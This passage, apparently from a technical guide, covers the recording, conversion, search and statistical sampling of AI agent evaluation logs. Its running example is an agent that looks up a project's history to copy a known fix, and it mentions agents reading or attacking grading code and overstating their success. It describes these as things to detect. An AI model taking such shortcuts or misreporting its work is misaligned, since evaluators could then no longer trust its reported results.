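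Retrying a failed evaluation creates a new log and copies the finished runs into it where possible. The old log stays in the directory, so an analyst who pools every file there may count the same runs twice. Keeping only logs with the status `success` usually prevents this.

Inspect can also retry a single run after an error, which discards more data. The log keeps the failed attempt's error and its events from the last model call onwards, but drops the earlier events. If the agent tried to read the grading code in its third step and the container crashed in its fortieth, the log would probably show the crash but not the third step. An evaluator looking for rare misbehaviour may therefore want to turn off automatic retries, or at least count the retried runs.

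### Four tables from one log

Four Python functions by UK AISI return Inspect's tables of evaluations, runs, messages and events as dataframes. Suppose the date library run belongs to an evaluation of 400 runs. The agent makes five tool calls (two rounds of tests, two looks at the history and one edit) and then submits its answer as plain text, which takes six calls to the model in total.

| Function | One row is | Default columns | The date library run |
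|---|---|---|---|
| `evals_df()` | One log | About 50, including model, settings and metrics | Shares one row with 399 other runs |
| `samples_df()` | One run | The run's summary, including score, tokens, time and errors | One row with a score of 1 |
| `messages_df()` | One message | Role, text and tool calls | 13 rows |
| `events_df()` | One event | None beyond identifiers and the log's location | At least 11 rows |

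The 13 messages are the system prompt, the bug report, six messages from the model and five tool results. The events include six model calls and five tool calls, plus sandbox events, the score and the boundaries of each span. A model call and a score have little in common, so `events_df()` has no default content columns, and the analyst chooses columns for the events of interest. Tool events do not include the model's name, so the analyst has to add it from the evaluation's data.

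The functions also differ in speed. `evals_df()` reads only headers, and `samples_df()` reads only summaries unless the analyst asks for more. The other two load every run in full, which is slow for hundreds of long transcripts. They can divide the work among processes, up to eight by default.

Joining tables whose rows represent different things can distort an average. If one run passes after 10 events and another fails after 90, the pass rate is 50%. But if an analyst joins the runs to their events and then averages the score column, the passing run contributes 10 rows and the failing run 90, so the query returns 10% without an error. The analyst can avoid this by first reducing the events to one value per run, such as whether the agent read the project history, and then joining that value to the scores.

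### How complete the record is

Inspect deliberately omits some data. It cuts sandbox output to 100 lines, and by default it keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. Users can turn on full recording, which makes the files larger. The model's reasoning may also be incomplete, because a harness can store only what the provider returns, which for some recent models is a summary or an encrypted block. Kirgis and colleagues consider reasoning especially important for log analysis because intentions often appear there before the agent acts.

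Other omissions were bugs. The UK AI Security Institute's release notes for October 2026 list fixes for runs that were missing when a program read a log, a scored run that was missing from the log of a cancelled evaluation, truncated logs that appeared empty, and agent commands that were missing from the transcript. The notes also list fixes for recorded model inputs and outputs that could change after the call.

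If Inspect wrote a run to an old log but failed to read it back, an analyst can recover the run with a newer version, but no later version can restore a command that never entered the transcript. In most logs, an analyst can check for missing runs because the number of rows in the runs table should equal the number of problems multiplied by the number of repetitions. There is no such check for missing actions, since nobody knows in advance how many commands an agent will issue.

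So a recorded command is much stronger evidence than the absence of one. If a scanner finds that 12 of 400 runs read the project history, and its matches are correct, then at least 12 runs did. If it finds none, the analyst should also check which version of Inspect produced the log, because Inspect changes quickly. The version is listed with the package versions in `eval`. Between mid-April and the end of October 2026, 81 releases followed version 0.3.206, or about three a week.

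Such changes can affect comparisons between agents. Some agents, such as Claude Code, have their own control loop, and Inspect connects to them through a "bridge" that relays their model calls. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to qualify business agents for deployment, notes that Inspect's transcript captures these model calls too. But Inspect only began recording a bridged agent's calls to tools outside its container as tool events on 21 October. An analyst who counts tool events in logs from before and after that date could mistake the change in recording for a change in behaviour. Model events are a better source for this comparison, because the model's output includes the tool calls it requested.

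People can also change a log after the evaluation. When a reviewer corrects a score through Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the original value and can record who made the change and why. Reviewers can also mark a run as invalid without deleting it. These records help with honest corrections, but they do not make a log tamper-proof. "Whoever wrote a log controls every field in it," the UK AI Security Institute warns. Even a log written in good faith may contain fields that Inspect did not verify. In the *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* log, for example, the model's name is a label that corresponds to a setting in the system's own web interface.

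A stored log also lets an evaluator apply a new scorer without running the agent again. As *READY or Not* notes, this works only if the log contains enough evidence for the new scorer. The date library transcript is enough to check for copying, but running new hidden tests would require the repaired files. Unless the agent or harness had saved those files, the evaluator would have to reconstruct them from the recorded edits. Results can also change when the scoring code changes. In August 2026, Inspect's `exact` scorer stopped accepting "world hello" as a match for "hello world".

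Rescoring also carries a security risk when the log comes from someone else, because it can run code that the log names. Retrying the evaluation can do the same, but reading or viewing the log does not. The UK AI Security Institute therefore advises users to rescore or retry only with logs they trust.

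## Docent, Harbor, OpenTelemetry and shared schemas: translating between formats

Analysts often move Inspect logs into another program to search them, and each program divides a run into different parts. Some fields transfer intact, some end up in a catch-all dictionary, and some are lost, depending largely on what each format's designers wanted to record.

### Docent's data model

Docent's outermost level is the collection, which holds one experiment. According to Transluce's *Analysis Plans* and the accompanying reference pages, a collection contains agent runs, the rubrics and labels people have created for them, and a list of users with access. Queries cannot cross collections, so comparing five models on a benchmark requires either putting all the runs in one collection or exporting the data and joining it by hand.

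Each agent run contains at least one transcript. A transcript holds the messages from a single agent's point of view, so most runs have one and a debate between two agents has two. Transcript groups are optional folders for related transcripts, and one group can contain another. If a planning agent directs three workers over two rounds, an analyst could create a group for each round to hold the workers' transcripts.

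Docent has four kinds of messages: system, user, assistant and tool. An assistant message can contain text, reasoning and tool calls, and a tool message contains a result and the identifier of the call that produced it. Reasoning blocks have a flag for redaction, so an analyst can distinguish hidden reasoning from no reasoning. Messages cannot yet hold images, audio or video, so Docent cannot store the screenshots that some computer-use agents work from.

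Everything else goes into metadata, which is free-form JSON that users can attach at any level. Docent requires no particular keys, although by convention scores go under `scores`. One line of DQL, Docent's query language, can return the average reward per model, but only if every run's metadata includes both the model and the reward. Transluce advises users to attach anything they may want to filter by to the run, not the collection. DQL treats metadata values as generic JSON, so an analyst has to convert durations to numbers before comparing them. Inspect's column definitions can catch a badly typed value at import, but in Docent it may go unnoticed until a query fails.

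### One run from Inspect to Docent

The table below applies Transluce's documented mapping for Inspect logs to the date library run. "Lost" means the mapping does not list the field. A custom importer can save some of these fields as metadata.

| In the Inspect log | In Docent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 13 messages, with five tool calls and their results | One transcript of 13 messages | Carries over |
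| Benchmark and model, from the header | Run metadata | Becomes untyped |
| Problem, repetition and `target` | Run metadata | Becomes untyped |
| Score of 1 | `scores`, with the original record in `scoring_metadata` | Becomes untyped |
| The dataset's own notes on the problem | Run metadata, merged with the header's fields | Becomes untyped, and names may collide |
| The run's primary identifier | A new identifier that Docent assigns | Replaced |
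| Model, tool and sandbox events, with their times | No equivalent level | Lost |
| Spans | Transcript groups could represent some of them | Lost |
| `store`, `limit`, errors and token counts | Could go in run metadata | Lost |

Losing the events does little harm here, because the call to `git log --all` is also in the messages. But if the scaffold had given the search to a second agent, that agent's conversation might appear only in the events, which the converter drops. The imported run would then show a four-line edit and a score of 1, with no sign that either agent had consulted the project history. Docent can represent the two agents as two transcripts, but the analyst would need an importer that rebuilds the second conversation from the model events.

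Converting a log can also change its scores. Transluce's example of a hand-written importer for Inspect logs records a run as correct if its score is "C" and incorrect otherwise. Reusing that code on a benchmark with partial credit would record every partial success as a failure. The built-in converter keeps the original score record as well, so its users can check the converted score against it.

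Transluce recommends having a coding agent write the importer for formats without a built-in converter. The agent produces a script and a written plan that lists how each field maps to Docent and which fields the agent intends to omit. Users can review the plan before the upload, which is probably the easiest time to catch a missing field.

### ATIF: steps for debugging and training

The Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF) was developed for Harbor, a framework for evaluating and optimizing agents. Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* describes it as a single format for debugging, visualization and training. It includes some unusual fields for training, such as the numerical IDs of the tokens in a model's completion, which were added for reinforcement learning.

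An ATIF file records the agent, its version and its model, and then lists numbered steps. Each step has a source (system, user or agent) and a message. An agent's step can also contain reasoning, tool calls, tool results, token counts and cost. Because ATIF puts each tool result in the same step as the call, the date library run has eight steps in ATIF but 13 messages in Inspect and Docent. An analyst comparing the length of runs across formats would have to correct for this.

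Harbor's core format, ATIF, has no dedicated field for a grade. Harbor stores the verifier's files and the trial's result next to the trajectory, so someone who shares only the ATIF file may leave out the score.

Harbor can convert the logs of several agents to ATIF. One of them, the coding agent OpenHands, records a running total of tokens, which the converter turns into a count for each step. For example, if the running totals in a three-step run are 500, 1,100 and 1,800, the counts should be 500, 600 and 700. If the converter copied the totals unchanged, an analyst who added them up would get 3,400 tokens for a run that used 1,800. Harbor's validator would probably accept the file, because it checks types, required fields, step numbers and references between tool calls and results, and the wrong counts would still be valid numbers.

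Docent can import ATIF files, but its converter stops with an error if a file contains images, references to subagents or a continuation of another trajectory. Transluce chose this over an approximate conversion. The error is inconvenient, but the analyst learns from it that Docent cannot represent part of the run.

### OpenTelemetry: operations and their timing

OpenTelemetry comes from conventional software engineering, where developers use it to follow a request through many services. A trace covers one request and consists of spans. Each span records one operation, with a name, a start and end time, attributes and usually a parent span. In Inspect, a span marks a stage that contains events, whereas in OpenTelemetry a single model call can be a span.

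Wang and colleagues describe systems that use these spans to connect a workflow to its agents, model calls and tool calls, including calls from one agent to another. This makes OpenTelemetry well suited to finding which operation was slow or which service an error came from. But it has no built-in equivalent of Docent's transcript, so Docent creates transcripts from OpenTelemetry data by looking for consistent messages across the model calls in a run. If a scaffold replaces the first half of a conversation with a summary, this method could split the conversation into two transcripts.

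Software can also write data at different times for different formats. According to NVIDIA's *Advanced Guide*, the company's NeMo Flow software holds ATIF events in memory until the program exports them, but does not do this for OpenTelemetry. A crash before the ATIF export could therefore leave an analyst with part of an OpenTelemetry trace and no ATIF file.

### Every Eval Ever: results and their context

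The Every Eval Ever schema mainly records scores. LLaMA 65B, for example, has two published scores on the knowledge test MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8, because the evaluators used different harnesses. The schema keeps both as valid records, along with the context that explains the difference.

A record has up to five blocks: the source of the result, the model and how the evaluator accessed it, the generation settings, the scores, and optional data on individual problems. The score block specifies whether a lower number is better, because 0.31 could be a good result on a toxicity test but a poor one on a coding test. Any agent messages and tool calls are part of the optional data, so a record can comply with the schema without containing a transcript.

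The project deliberately accepts incomplete records because a stricter standard would exclude most existing results. By May 2026 it had collected results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks from 31 reporting formats. It prescribes a standard form for model names, which would help with data like Terminal-Bench's, where names are inconsistent. The schema's model block assumes one model per evaluation. In EvalEval's *Review summary*, a reviewer asked about evaluations in which one model routes or delegates work to others, and support for these was deferred to a more modular version of the schema.

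### Same structure, different meaning

The November 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues provides ten criteria for comparing logging approaches. Three concern *where* a system logs: across a whole execution, at individual calls to models or tools, or in communication between agents and other components. Five concern *what* it logs: the state and identity of the agents, inputs and results, reasoning, permissions, and runtime data such as cost. The last two concern *how* it logs, either from inside the agent's software or by intercepting traffic at a boundary.

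Most of the systems in the survey log from inside, and they record inputs and results more consistently than reasoning or permissions. In the date library example, a typical log would show that the agent read the project history, but not whether it had permission to.

Logging at a boundary outside the agent can capture actions that the agent's own software misses. AgentSight, one of the systems in the survey, observes encrypted model traffic and operating-system activity this way. If the repair agent had written a script that called `git log`, a record of tool calls might show only the script's name, while an operating-system monitor could show the `git log` command. The analyst would then have to work out which agent caused it, because data collected from outside usually carries less context. Few systems combine logging inside the agent with logging at the boundary.

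Once the logs exist, someone has to bring them into a common form. The survey describes several ways of doing this:

- ADP maps each dataset's actions and observations to standard types, and each new source needs its own mapping.
- VCC works like a compiler. It parses a raw trace into typed elements and generates several views from them, but each new trace format still needs its own parser.
- FOAP uses a language model to normalize events while the agent is running, and keeps the raw events. It copes better with changing formats, but in a prototype test it succeeded less often as the events became more varied.

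Wang and colleagues conclude that records can share a structure without meaning the same thing. They base this judgement on comparing designs, and their survey does not measure how often such mismatches cause errors. Transluce's documentation contains an example. It recommends a `task_id` field for grouping runs by task. In its example importer for Inspect, `task_id` holds the name of the whole benchmark, because that is what Inspect means by "task". In its example for τ-bench, the same field holds the simulated customer's user ID. A query that groups by `task_id` would run without an error on a collection containing both, but the groups would not be comparable.

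The `sample_id` field has a similar problem. In Inspect's tables it identifies one run, but in the example importer it identifies the problem, so five attempts at the same problem share one value. Conversion can also change a message's role. Docent's converter for NeMo Gym, a library for building reinforcement learning environments, turns "developer" messages into "system" messages, so the role no longer shows which of the two the agent received.

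As a remedy, Wang and colleagues suggest that future research develop "semantic contracts", which would define terms such as message, delegation and state transition in the same way for every framework. Within a single team, a written definition of each metadata field would be enough to prevent the `task_id` problem.

### A minimum record for each question

None of these formats guarantees that a log can answer a particular question, so an evaluator should decide what to record by starting from the questions. Besides the full instructions for judging shortcuts, Kirgis and colleagues call for the outcome of every task when an analyst wants to relate behaviour to success. Transluce adds that finding wrong answer keys requires the exact expected answer, and that explaining failures in software tasks requires the tests and their error output. Together with the survey's criteria, this advice suggests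 the following minimum, in addition to the messages and tool calls:

| Question | Also record | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent take a shortcut? | All instructions and constraints, and the intended solution | An unusual method and a forbidden one look alike |
| Why did the agent fail? | Score, test output, errors, and any limit that stopped the run | A timeout looks like a wrong answer |
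| Is the task faulty? | Expected answer, and the grader's input and decision | Nobody can check the grader |
| Does a behaviour accompany success? | Outcome, task, model and repetition for every run | The behaviour can be counted but not compared |
| Did the agent exceed its authority? | Permissions in force at each action | Allowed and forbidden actions look alike |

Some fields may not be worth recording, since each one adds to storage costs and the risk of exposure. Wang and colleagues suggest testing this by withholding one type of record at a time and checking which analyses get worse. An evaluator could, for example, remove the intended solution from the records of runs with known shortcuts and count how many of the shortcuts a reader still finds.

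The reader also should not always receive the whole record. When Kirgis and colleagues looked for faulty tasks in τ-bench, they gave their LLM judges the prompt, the log, the agent's submission and the expected answer, but withheld the benchmark's verdict. Separate fields make this possible, but an analyst can also leave out a needed field by accident. Docent hides metadata from the readers in an analysis plan by default, and the expected answer from an Inspect log ends up in metadata, so a reader looking for shortcuts won't receive it unless the analyst includes it.

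### Is it too early for a standard?

Kirgis and colleagues call for interoperable formats, which they consider crucial for reliable and reproducible log analysis. They acknowledge that the current variety of formats is useful in the short run because it helps the field avoid settling too early on inferior designs.

A shared format would save a lot of work. Harbor lists six agents that produce ATIF. Connecting six native formats to four analysis programs would take 24 converters if every pair needed its own, but only ten if each agent had one converter into a shared format and each program had one out of it. Fewer converters would also mean fewer places to make a mistake like the one with running totals, although a mistake in a shared converter would affect everyone who used it.

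The worry about settling on a standard too early is strongest for runs with several agents, because developers have not agreed on how to represent them. Docent gives each agent its own transcript. *atif*, an independent Python package for version 1.8 of ATIF, supports subagent trajectories embedded in the main trajectory. The plugin described in NVIDIA's *Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF)* writes one file for each top-level agent and keeps nested agents in the parent's trajectory. Nobody has shown which arrangement makes delegation easiest to analyze, so choosing one as the standard now would be a guess.

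Versioning reduces the risk. ATIF added an optional top-level field for custom data in version 1.1 and optional token IDs in 1.3 and 1.4. Every Eval Ever also adds fields without rewriting old records. This works well for new fields, but changing the meaning of an existing one is harder, because every program that reads it then has to treat old and new files differently.

Free-form fields give developers room to experiment, but the data in them is harder for other programs to use. NVIDIA's *nat.atif* relaxes some of ATIF's rules and stores timing and ancestry data in the format's `extra` field. Other programs can read the file, but they can't interpret that data unless they support NVIDIA's conventions.

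On balance, there is a strong case for a small standard but not for a complete one. Developers could agree now on how to record identifiers, message roles, timestamps, the link between a tool call and its result, and whether a higher score is better. They could leave the structure of multi-agent runs open. Evaluators should keep the original logs, because an analyst who still has the Inspect file, for example, can redo a bad conversion.

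### Redaction and gated access

A common format does not help outsiders who cannot obtain the logs. Kirgis and colleagues expect benchmark creators and model developers to resist publishing them because of concerns about contamination, trade secrets and privacy. They recommend anonymizing transcripts and giving independent evaluators gated access, and they want developers to release logs on these terms by default for new models and major benchmarks. The leaderboards for SWE-bench, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have already begun to publish logs.

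It is hard to prevent contamination by redaction, because the material that would spoil a benchmark is often also the evidence. To show that the repair agent copied the maintainers' fix, an evaluator has to show the fix. Publishing it could put the answer into later models' training data, but readers couldn't check the claim without it. Gated access is better here, although readers without access have to trust those who have it.

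Redaction works better for personal data, if it is consistent. If an evaluator deletes every customer's name from a customer-service log, nobody can tell whether the agent gave one customer's booking details to another. Giving each customer their own pseudonym and using it throughout the log preserves that evidence. The evaluator has to replace names in tool arguments, tool results and metadata as well as in messages, or the original names may remain there.

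Docent manages access by collection. An evaluator who wants to share redacted runs with outsiders and keep the full versions private therefore needs two collections, and no query can cover both. Docent also assigns new identifiers at each upload, so the evaluator should store the same identifier for each run in the metadata of both copies. Otherwise, an outsider who finds a suspicious run in the redacted collection has no simple way to tell the evaluator which original to check.

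## How logs are searched: SQL over fields, language models over text

Once the runs are in a common form, an analyst can search them with SQL or a language model. A SQL query over the fields can count the runs that hit their token limit or average the score for each model, and it gives the same answer every time on the same data. A language model can read the text and judge whether an agent copied the maintainers' fix, which no field records, but it costs money for every token and may give a different answer next time.

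Most analyses alternate between SQL and language models. A query selects the runs, a language model labels each one, and the labels become a new field that another query can count by model or task. hamel.dev's *How to Process Documents at Scale with LLMs* calls such readings "semantic operators", the free-text counterparts of SQL's SELECT, GROUP BY and JOIN. Unlike GROUP BY, though, a language model sometimes puts an item in the wrong group.

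### Filtering and pattern matching in Scout

Inspect Scout can scan either a directory of Inspect logs or a transcript database, which Meridian Labs' *Transcripts Database* describes as a set of Parquet files (a format for storing tables) on a local disk or a remote store. Each row is one transcript. According to Meridian Labs' *Database Schema*, the only mandatory column is `transcript_id`, though most scanners also need the messages. Model, task, score, token count and the limit that stopped the run are optional. An analyst can add other columns and filter on any of them. Because scores are optional, a filter for successful runs will leave out transcripts from sources that didn't record them.

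Scout translates the filtering functions listed in Meridian Labs' *Transcript API* into SQL. In an example from Meridian Labs' *Workflow*, the analyst uses two conditions to select the runs of OpenAI models on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, from an archive with many benchmarks and models. The analyst then copies these runs into a new database so that the data stay the same for the whole project. To get a random sample, the analyst has to shuffle the transcripts, not just limit their number. A fixed seed is preferable because it lets others draw the same sample.

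The cheaper of Scout's two ready-made scanners matches patterns. According to Meridian Labs' *Grep Scanner*, it returns the number of matches, a snippet of text around each one and references to the messages. For the date library, an analyst could search for `git log --all` only in tool events, so that a bug report mentioning the command no longer matches. But Scout searches a tool's output as well as its arguments, so a run would also match if the agent opened a README file that recommended `git log --all`. A run in which the agent typed `git log --oneline --all` would not match. A regular expression can cover such variants if the analyst thinks of them.

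### Language-model scanners and their results

Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* gives the default prompt for Scout's other ready-made scanner. The prompt contains the numbered messages, the analyst's question, a request for an explanation that refers to messages by number, and instructions for formatting the answer. The answer can be a yes or no, a number, text, one or more labels, or a structured object with several fields. Scout extracts the answer and turns the message numbers into links.

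Dubois and colleagues replaced their keyword search for refusals with a language model scanner that gave a structured answer. One field recorded whether the agent had refused, and another recorded the type of refusal (none, partial, indirect or critical). When they tried the scanner on a few transcripts, the scanning model sometimes continued the hacking challenge instead of grading the agent's attempt, so they made the task explicit in the prompt.

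Scout leaves out system messages by default. If the date library's system prompt forbids the agent to consult the project history, the reader would see the agent open the history but would not see the rule against it. An analyst looking for rule violations should include system messages.

Scout puts the results in a table that repeats each run's model, task, score and token count next to the scanner's value and explanation. An analyst can compute refusal rates by model from this table alone, but has to check that it includes every scanned run. UK AISI's *Scanners* notes that a scanner often returns a result only when it detects something. A table with 30 rows could therefore come from a scan of 30 runs or of 10,000.

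Failed readings also affect the denominator of any rate calculated from the labels. The scanning model's content filter may block a transcript. Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* gives a default of three retries when this happens. If those fail, the run has no label, which is different from a negative label. Transcripts about hacking or biology are presumably the most likely to trigger a filter, so the missing labels could be concentrated in the runs that matter most to a safety evaluator.

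### What DQL can do

In Docent, the queries are in DQL. This one returns the number of runs and the average reward for each model:

```sql
SELECT metadata_json->>'model' AS model,
       COUNT(id) AS runs,
       AVG(CAST(metadata_json->'scores'->>'reward'
           AS DOUBLE PRECISION)) AS mean_reward
FROM agent_runs
GROUP BY metadata_json->>'model'
```

The arrows look up a key in the metadata, and `CAST` turns the stored text into a number.

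Transluce confines each DQL query to one collection. Queries are also read-only, so a badly written one cannot damage the data. Each query must be a single statement, though it can build intermediate tables first. It must also name its columns, because DQL rejects `SELECT *`. Transluce lists `COUNT(*)` as unsupported too but uses it in some examples, so counting a named column is safer.

The server returns at most 10,000 rows. This does not affect the query above, which returns one row per model even if the collection has 50,000 runs. A query that lists those runs would return only 10,000 of them, and the analyst would have to page through the rest with `LIMIT` and `OFFSET`, in a fixed order so that no run is repeated or skipped.

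DQL handles message text less conveniently. Transluce's *DQL Schema* explains that Docent stores messages as raw bytes, which a query has to decode before it can count the messages. For questions about what the messages mean, Docent has reading steps, which pass the rows a query returns to a language model. Later queries can use the model's output.

### A pipeline in four steps

Transluce illustrates the combination with a short program that looks for common mistakes in a collection:

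| Step | Type | What it does | Rows | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query | Selects 100 transcripts | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | Reading | Summarizes the agent's mistakes in one or two sentences | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | Query | Gathers the summaries into one list | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Reading | Groups the summaries into 5–10 categories | 1 | 1 |

A person can inspect all four steps before Docent makes any of the 101 calls. The example uses a small model for the 100 summaries and a larger one for the final grouping.

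Docent makes one model call for each row of a query's result and fills in the prompt with values from that row's columns. The query in step 1 returns 100 rows with a single column, the transcript's identifier. The prompt in step 2 declares that column to be a transcript, so Docent looks up each identifier and inserts the full conversation. If the analyst had declared it to be text, Docent would have inserted only the 36-character identifier, and the model would have had no conversation to check for the agent's mistakes.

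Step 3 uses the SQL function `array_agg` to collect all 100 summaries into a list in one row, so step 4 makes one call that contains all of them. If the query had grouped the summaries by task, and there were 20 tasks, it would have returned 20 lists and step 4 would have made 20 calls. So the query determines how many calls step 4 makes and which summaries each call contains, without any change to the prompt.

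Duplicate rows from a careless join therefore cost money as well as distorting averages. If each run has three transcripts, an analyst who joins the runs to their transcripts and selects the run's identifier pays to have each run read three times.

Step 1 takes the first 100 transcripts in order of identifier. Docent's identifiers are random and unrelated to the model, task or score, so this gives a random sample. Sorting by upload time could have returned 100 runs of whichever model the evaluator tested first. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) also sorts by identifier to draw 200 solved runs from SWE-rebench, a software benchmark. The method returns the same 100 transcripts every time, which makes the analysis easier to reproduce, but an analyst who has refined a prompt on those transcripts needs different ones to test it.

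The model in step 4 receives only the summaries, so if a summary omits a mistake, no category can include it. Transluce's *Docent Agent* warns that citations have a similar limit, because a step can cite only what it receives directly. A category can therefore cite only a summary, and a person checking the category has to go from the summary to the transcript.

### Choosing what the reader receives

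A reading step can include just part of a conversation. Transluce's *Reading Steps* describes a DQL function, `transcript_slice`, that selects a range of messages. The range −5 to −1 selects the last five. The range can also vary between runs. For instance, if the metadata include the position of the first error, a query can select the three messages on either side of it.

In the date library run, the last five of the 13 messages are the edit, its result, the second round of tests, their output and the submission. The agent consulted the project history in the four messages before those. A reader given only the last five would find a correct four-line repair and no sign of copying. The analyst would be wrong to apply that answer to the whole run, even though it is correct for those five messages.

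The analyst uses a setting called a context config to reveal metadata that Docent hides by default, such as the task's difficulty. This setting can also restrict the reading to some of a run's transcripts, but it does not change which runs the query selects.

An output schema fixes the form of the language model's answer. To check for copying, it might require a field `copied` that allows only "yes", "no" and "unclear", and an `explanation` with citations. Without the fixed values, the model might return "yes" in one reading and "the agent probably copied" in another, and a query would count them as different answers. The schema makes the answers countable but doesn't ensure that they are correct.

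Citations make the answers easier to check. Docent keeps the original message numbers in a slice, so a citation points to the right message in the full transcript. Dubois and colleagues report that scanners sometimes describe content that is clearly not in the transcript, and that requiring a citation reduces this. They also recommend asking for the explanation before the grade. A citation shows that the passage exists, but a person still has to decide whether it supports the label. For example, a link to the message with `git log --all` shows that the agent listed the history, but a person has to check what the agent then opened and wrote to tell whether it copied the fix.

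### Hiding or revealing the score

A query can select runs by score without showing the score to the language model that reads them. In the SWE-rebench example, the query selects only solved runs, and the language model gets the conversation without metadata. Scout's default prompt also omits the score, although an analyst can add it.

Seeing the score could change how a language model judges a run. Suppose a model looks for poor planning in 200 runs that passed and 200 that failed. Without the scores, it finds poor planning in 40 runs of each group. With the scores, it judges the passing runs more leniently and the failing runs more strictly, and finds 20 cases among the passes and 60 among the failures. The total is still 80, but poor planning now appears three times as common among failures. The analyst may mistake it for a cause of failure, when the difference arose only because the model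 saw the scores.

Other questions cannot be answered well without the score. If the agent's own tests pass but the hidden tests fail, the transcript looks like a success throughout, and a reader asked to diagnose the problem may conclude there is none. Dubois and colleagues therefore list the original scores among the context an analyst may want to supply.

A sensible rule is to hide the score when the analyst will later compare the labels with it, and to reveal it for diagnosis. An analyst who needs both can label the runs without scores first and diagnose the failures in a separate reading. A prompt such as "Why did this agent fail?" reveals the score even when the metadata are hidden. The analyst can measure how much the score affects a particular reader by comparing that reader's labels for the same runs with and without it.

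### The cost of reading everything

Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts* notes that a single transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. Suppose that an evaluator has 10,000 transcripts of 200,000 tokens each:

10,000 × 200,000 = 2,000,000,000 tokens.

At an assumed price of $1 per million input tokens, reading the whole collection once costs $2,000. Each revision of the prompt means paying that again, and asking ten questions separately costs $20,000. Batch processing typically halves the price but can take up to a day, according to Meridian Labs. Since April 2026, Scout has arranged its prompts so that several scanners can share a cached copy of the same transcript on Anthropic's models (Meridian Labs, 2026). Asking all ten questions in one call would avoid most of the repetition, but Dubois and colleagues consider it an open question how much accuracy suffers when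 a scanner looks for several behaviours at once.

There are several ways to reduce the cost or to make long transcripts manageable. The table applies each to the same 10,000 transcripts and ignores the short instructions in each prompt:

| Method | Tokens read | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read every run in full | 2 billion | Details buried in a long transcript |
| Read a random sample of 400 runs | 80 million | Rare behaviour |
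| Read the last 10,000 tokens of each run | 100 million | Anything that happened earlier |
| Read every run in chunks | 2 billion | Evidence spread over several chunks |
| Search for patterns, then read the 5% of runs that match | 100 million | Behaviour that matches no pattern |
| Summarize every run, then read the summaries | Just over 2 billion | Anything the summaries omit |

Chunking splits a long transcript into pieces that fit in the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process in one call. It doesn't save tokens, but it may improve accuracy, since language models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text. Scout splits a transcript when it exceeds 80% of the window, so a 200,000-token transcript would become two chunks for a model with a 200,000-token window. The model answers the same question about each chunk separately, and a rule called a reducer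 combines the answers.

Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent* lists a default reducer for each type of answer, but the defaults do not suit every question. For a yes-or-no question, a "yes" on any chunk makes the answer for the whole run "yes". If the reader independently gives a false alarm on 2% of chunks, a run of ten chunks has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18% chance of a false alarm. For numbers, Scout takes the mean, so a run with six tool errors in its first chunk and none in the next two gets a value of 2. The built-in reducers do not include a sum, so an analyst who wants the total has to write one.

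When Scout splits a transcript into chunks, by default it keeps the last chunk's structured answer. This is a problem for refusal scanners that return structured answers, like that of Dubois and colleagues. They analyzed whole transcripts because an agent may refuse at first and comply later, which they count as a partial refusal. If Scout splits such a run between the refusal and the compliance, the last chunk contains no refusal, and the whole run gets that chunk's label.

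Scout can also read each agent's conversation separately in a run with several agents. If one agent lists the date library's history and another edits the parser, neither conversation contains enough evidence to establish copying unless the first agent's report to the second includes the fix. Scout does not combine results across agents, so the analyst has to do it.

Unlike chunking, a cheap first pass saves a lot of money but can miss cases, which then never reach the full reading. If the first pass catches 70% of the real cases and the full reading recognizes 90% of those, the pipeline finds 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of the real cases. A small language model is a more flexible first pass than a pattern search, but it still has to process all 2 billion tokens, although at a lower price.

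Summaries are most useful when the analyst has more than one question. At 100 tokens each, the 10,000 summaries total 1 million tokens, so answering a second question from them means processing a two-thousandth as many tokens as rereading the transcripts. If a million tokens is too long for one call, the analyst can summarize by task first and then combine those summaries, losing more detail at each level. However, a summary written to answer a question about mistakes may omit other details, such as whether the agent suspected it was being tested.

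People sometimes cannot realistically read the logs in full. METR's *Hugging Face incident report* (2026) describes an investigation involving about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, for which METR had to delegate much of the analysis.

### How precise a sample is

Of these methods, random sampling is the only one whose error the analyst can calculate in advance. If a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen runs shows a behaviour, the standard error of the estimate is

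SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If a reader finds copying in 20 of 400 sampled runs, the estimated rate is 5%, with a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95/400) = 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 2.9% to 7.1%. To halve the standard error, the analyst has to read four times as many runs. The size of the whole collection hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so a sample of 400 gives about the same precision for a collection of 10,000 runs as for one of a million.

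Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, for example, found severe overselling, in which an agent makes misleading claims about its success, in 1.8% of 4,788 transcripts from a public dataset. The formula gives a standard error of 0.19 points and an interval from about 1.4% to 2.2%. This calculation is valid only for a random sample, and Transluce cautions that different models ran on different, non-random parts of the data. A larger sample would not make a comparison between those models reliable. The formula also doesn't account for the reader's labeling mistakes.

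The formula is unreliable for rare behaviour. If the reader finds no cases in 400 runs, the standard error is zero, although the true rate could easily be higher. A common approximation puts the upper end of the 95% interval at 3/*n*, which is 0.75% here, or 75 of the 10,000 runs. If only five of the 10,000 runs contain an attempt to attack the grading code, a sample of 400 has about an 82% chance of missing all five.

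An analyst looking for such cases is better off choosing runs deliberately than sampling at random. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at successful runs with suspiciously few steps, runs that stopped near a limit, and tasks on which repeated attempts scored very differently. A sample chosen this way is good for discovering behaviour, but its raw percentages are poor estimates for the whole collection.

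Weighting can correct for the selection if the analyst knows how many runs each group contains. Suppose that a pattern search flags 500 of the 10,000 runs, and the analyst reads 200 flagged and 200 unflagged runs, chosen at random within each group. The reader finds copying in 80 of the flagged runs (40%) and two of the unflagged ones (1%). The raw share is 82 of 400, or 20.5%. The weighted estimate is

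0.40 × 500 + 0.01 × 9,500 = 200 + 95 = 295 runs,

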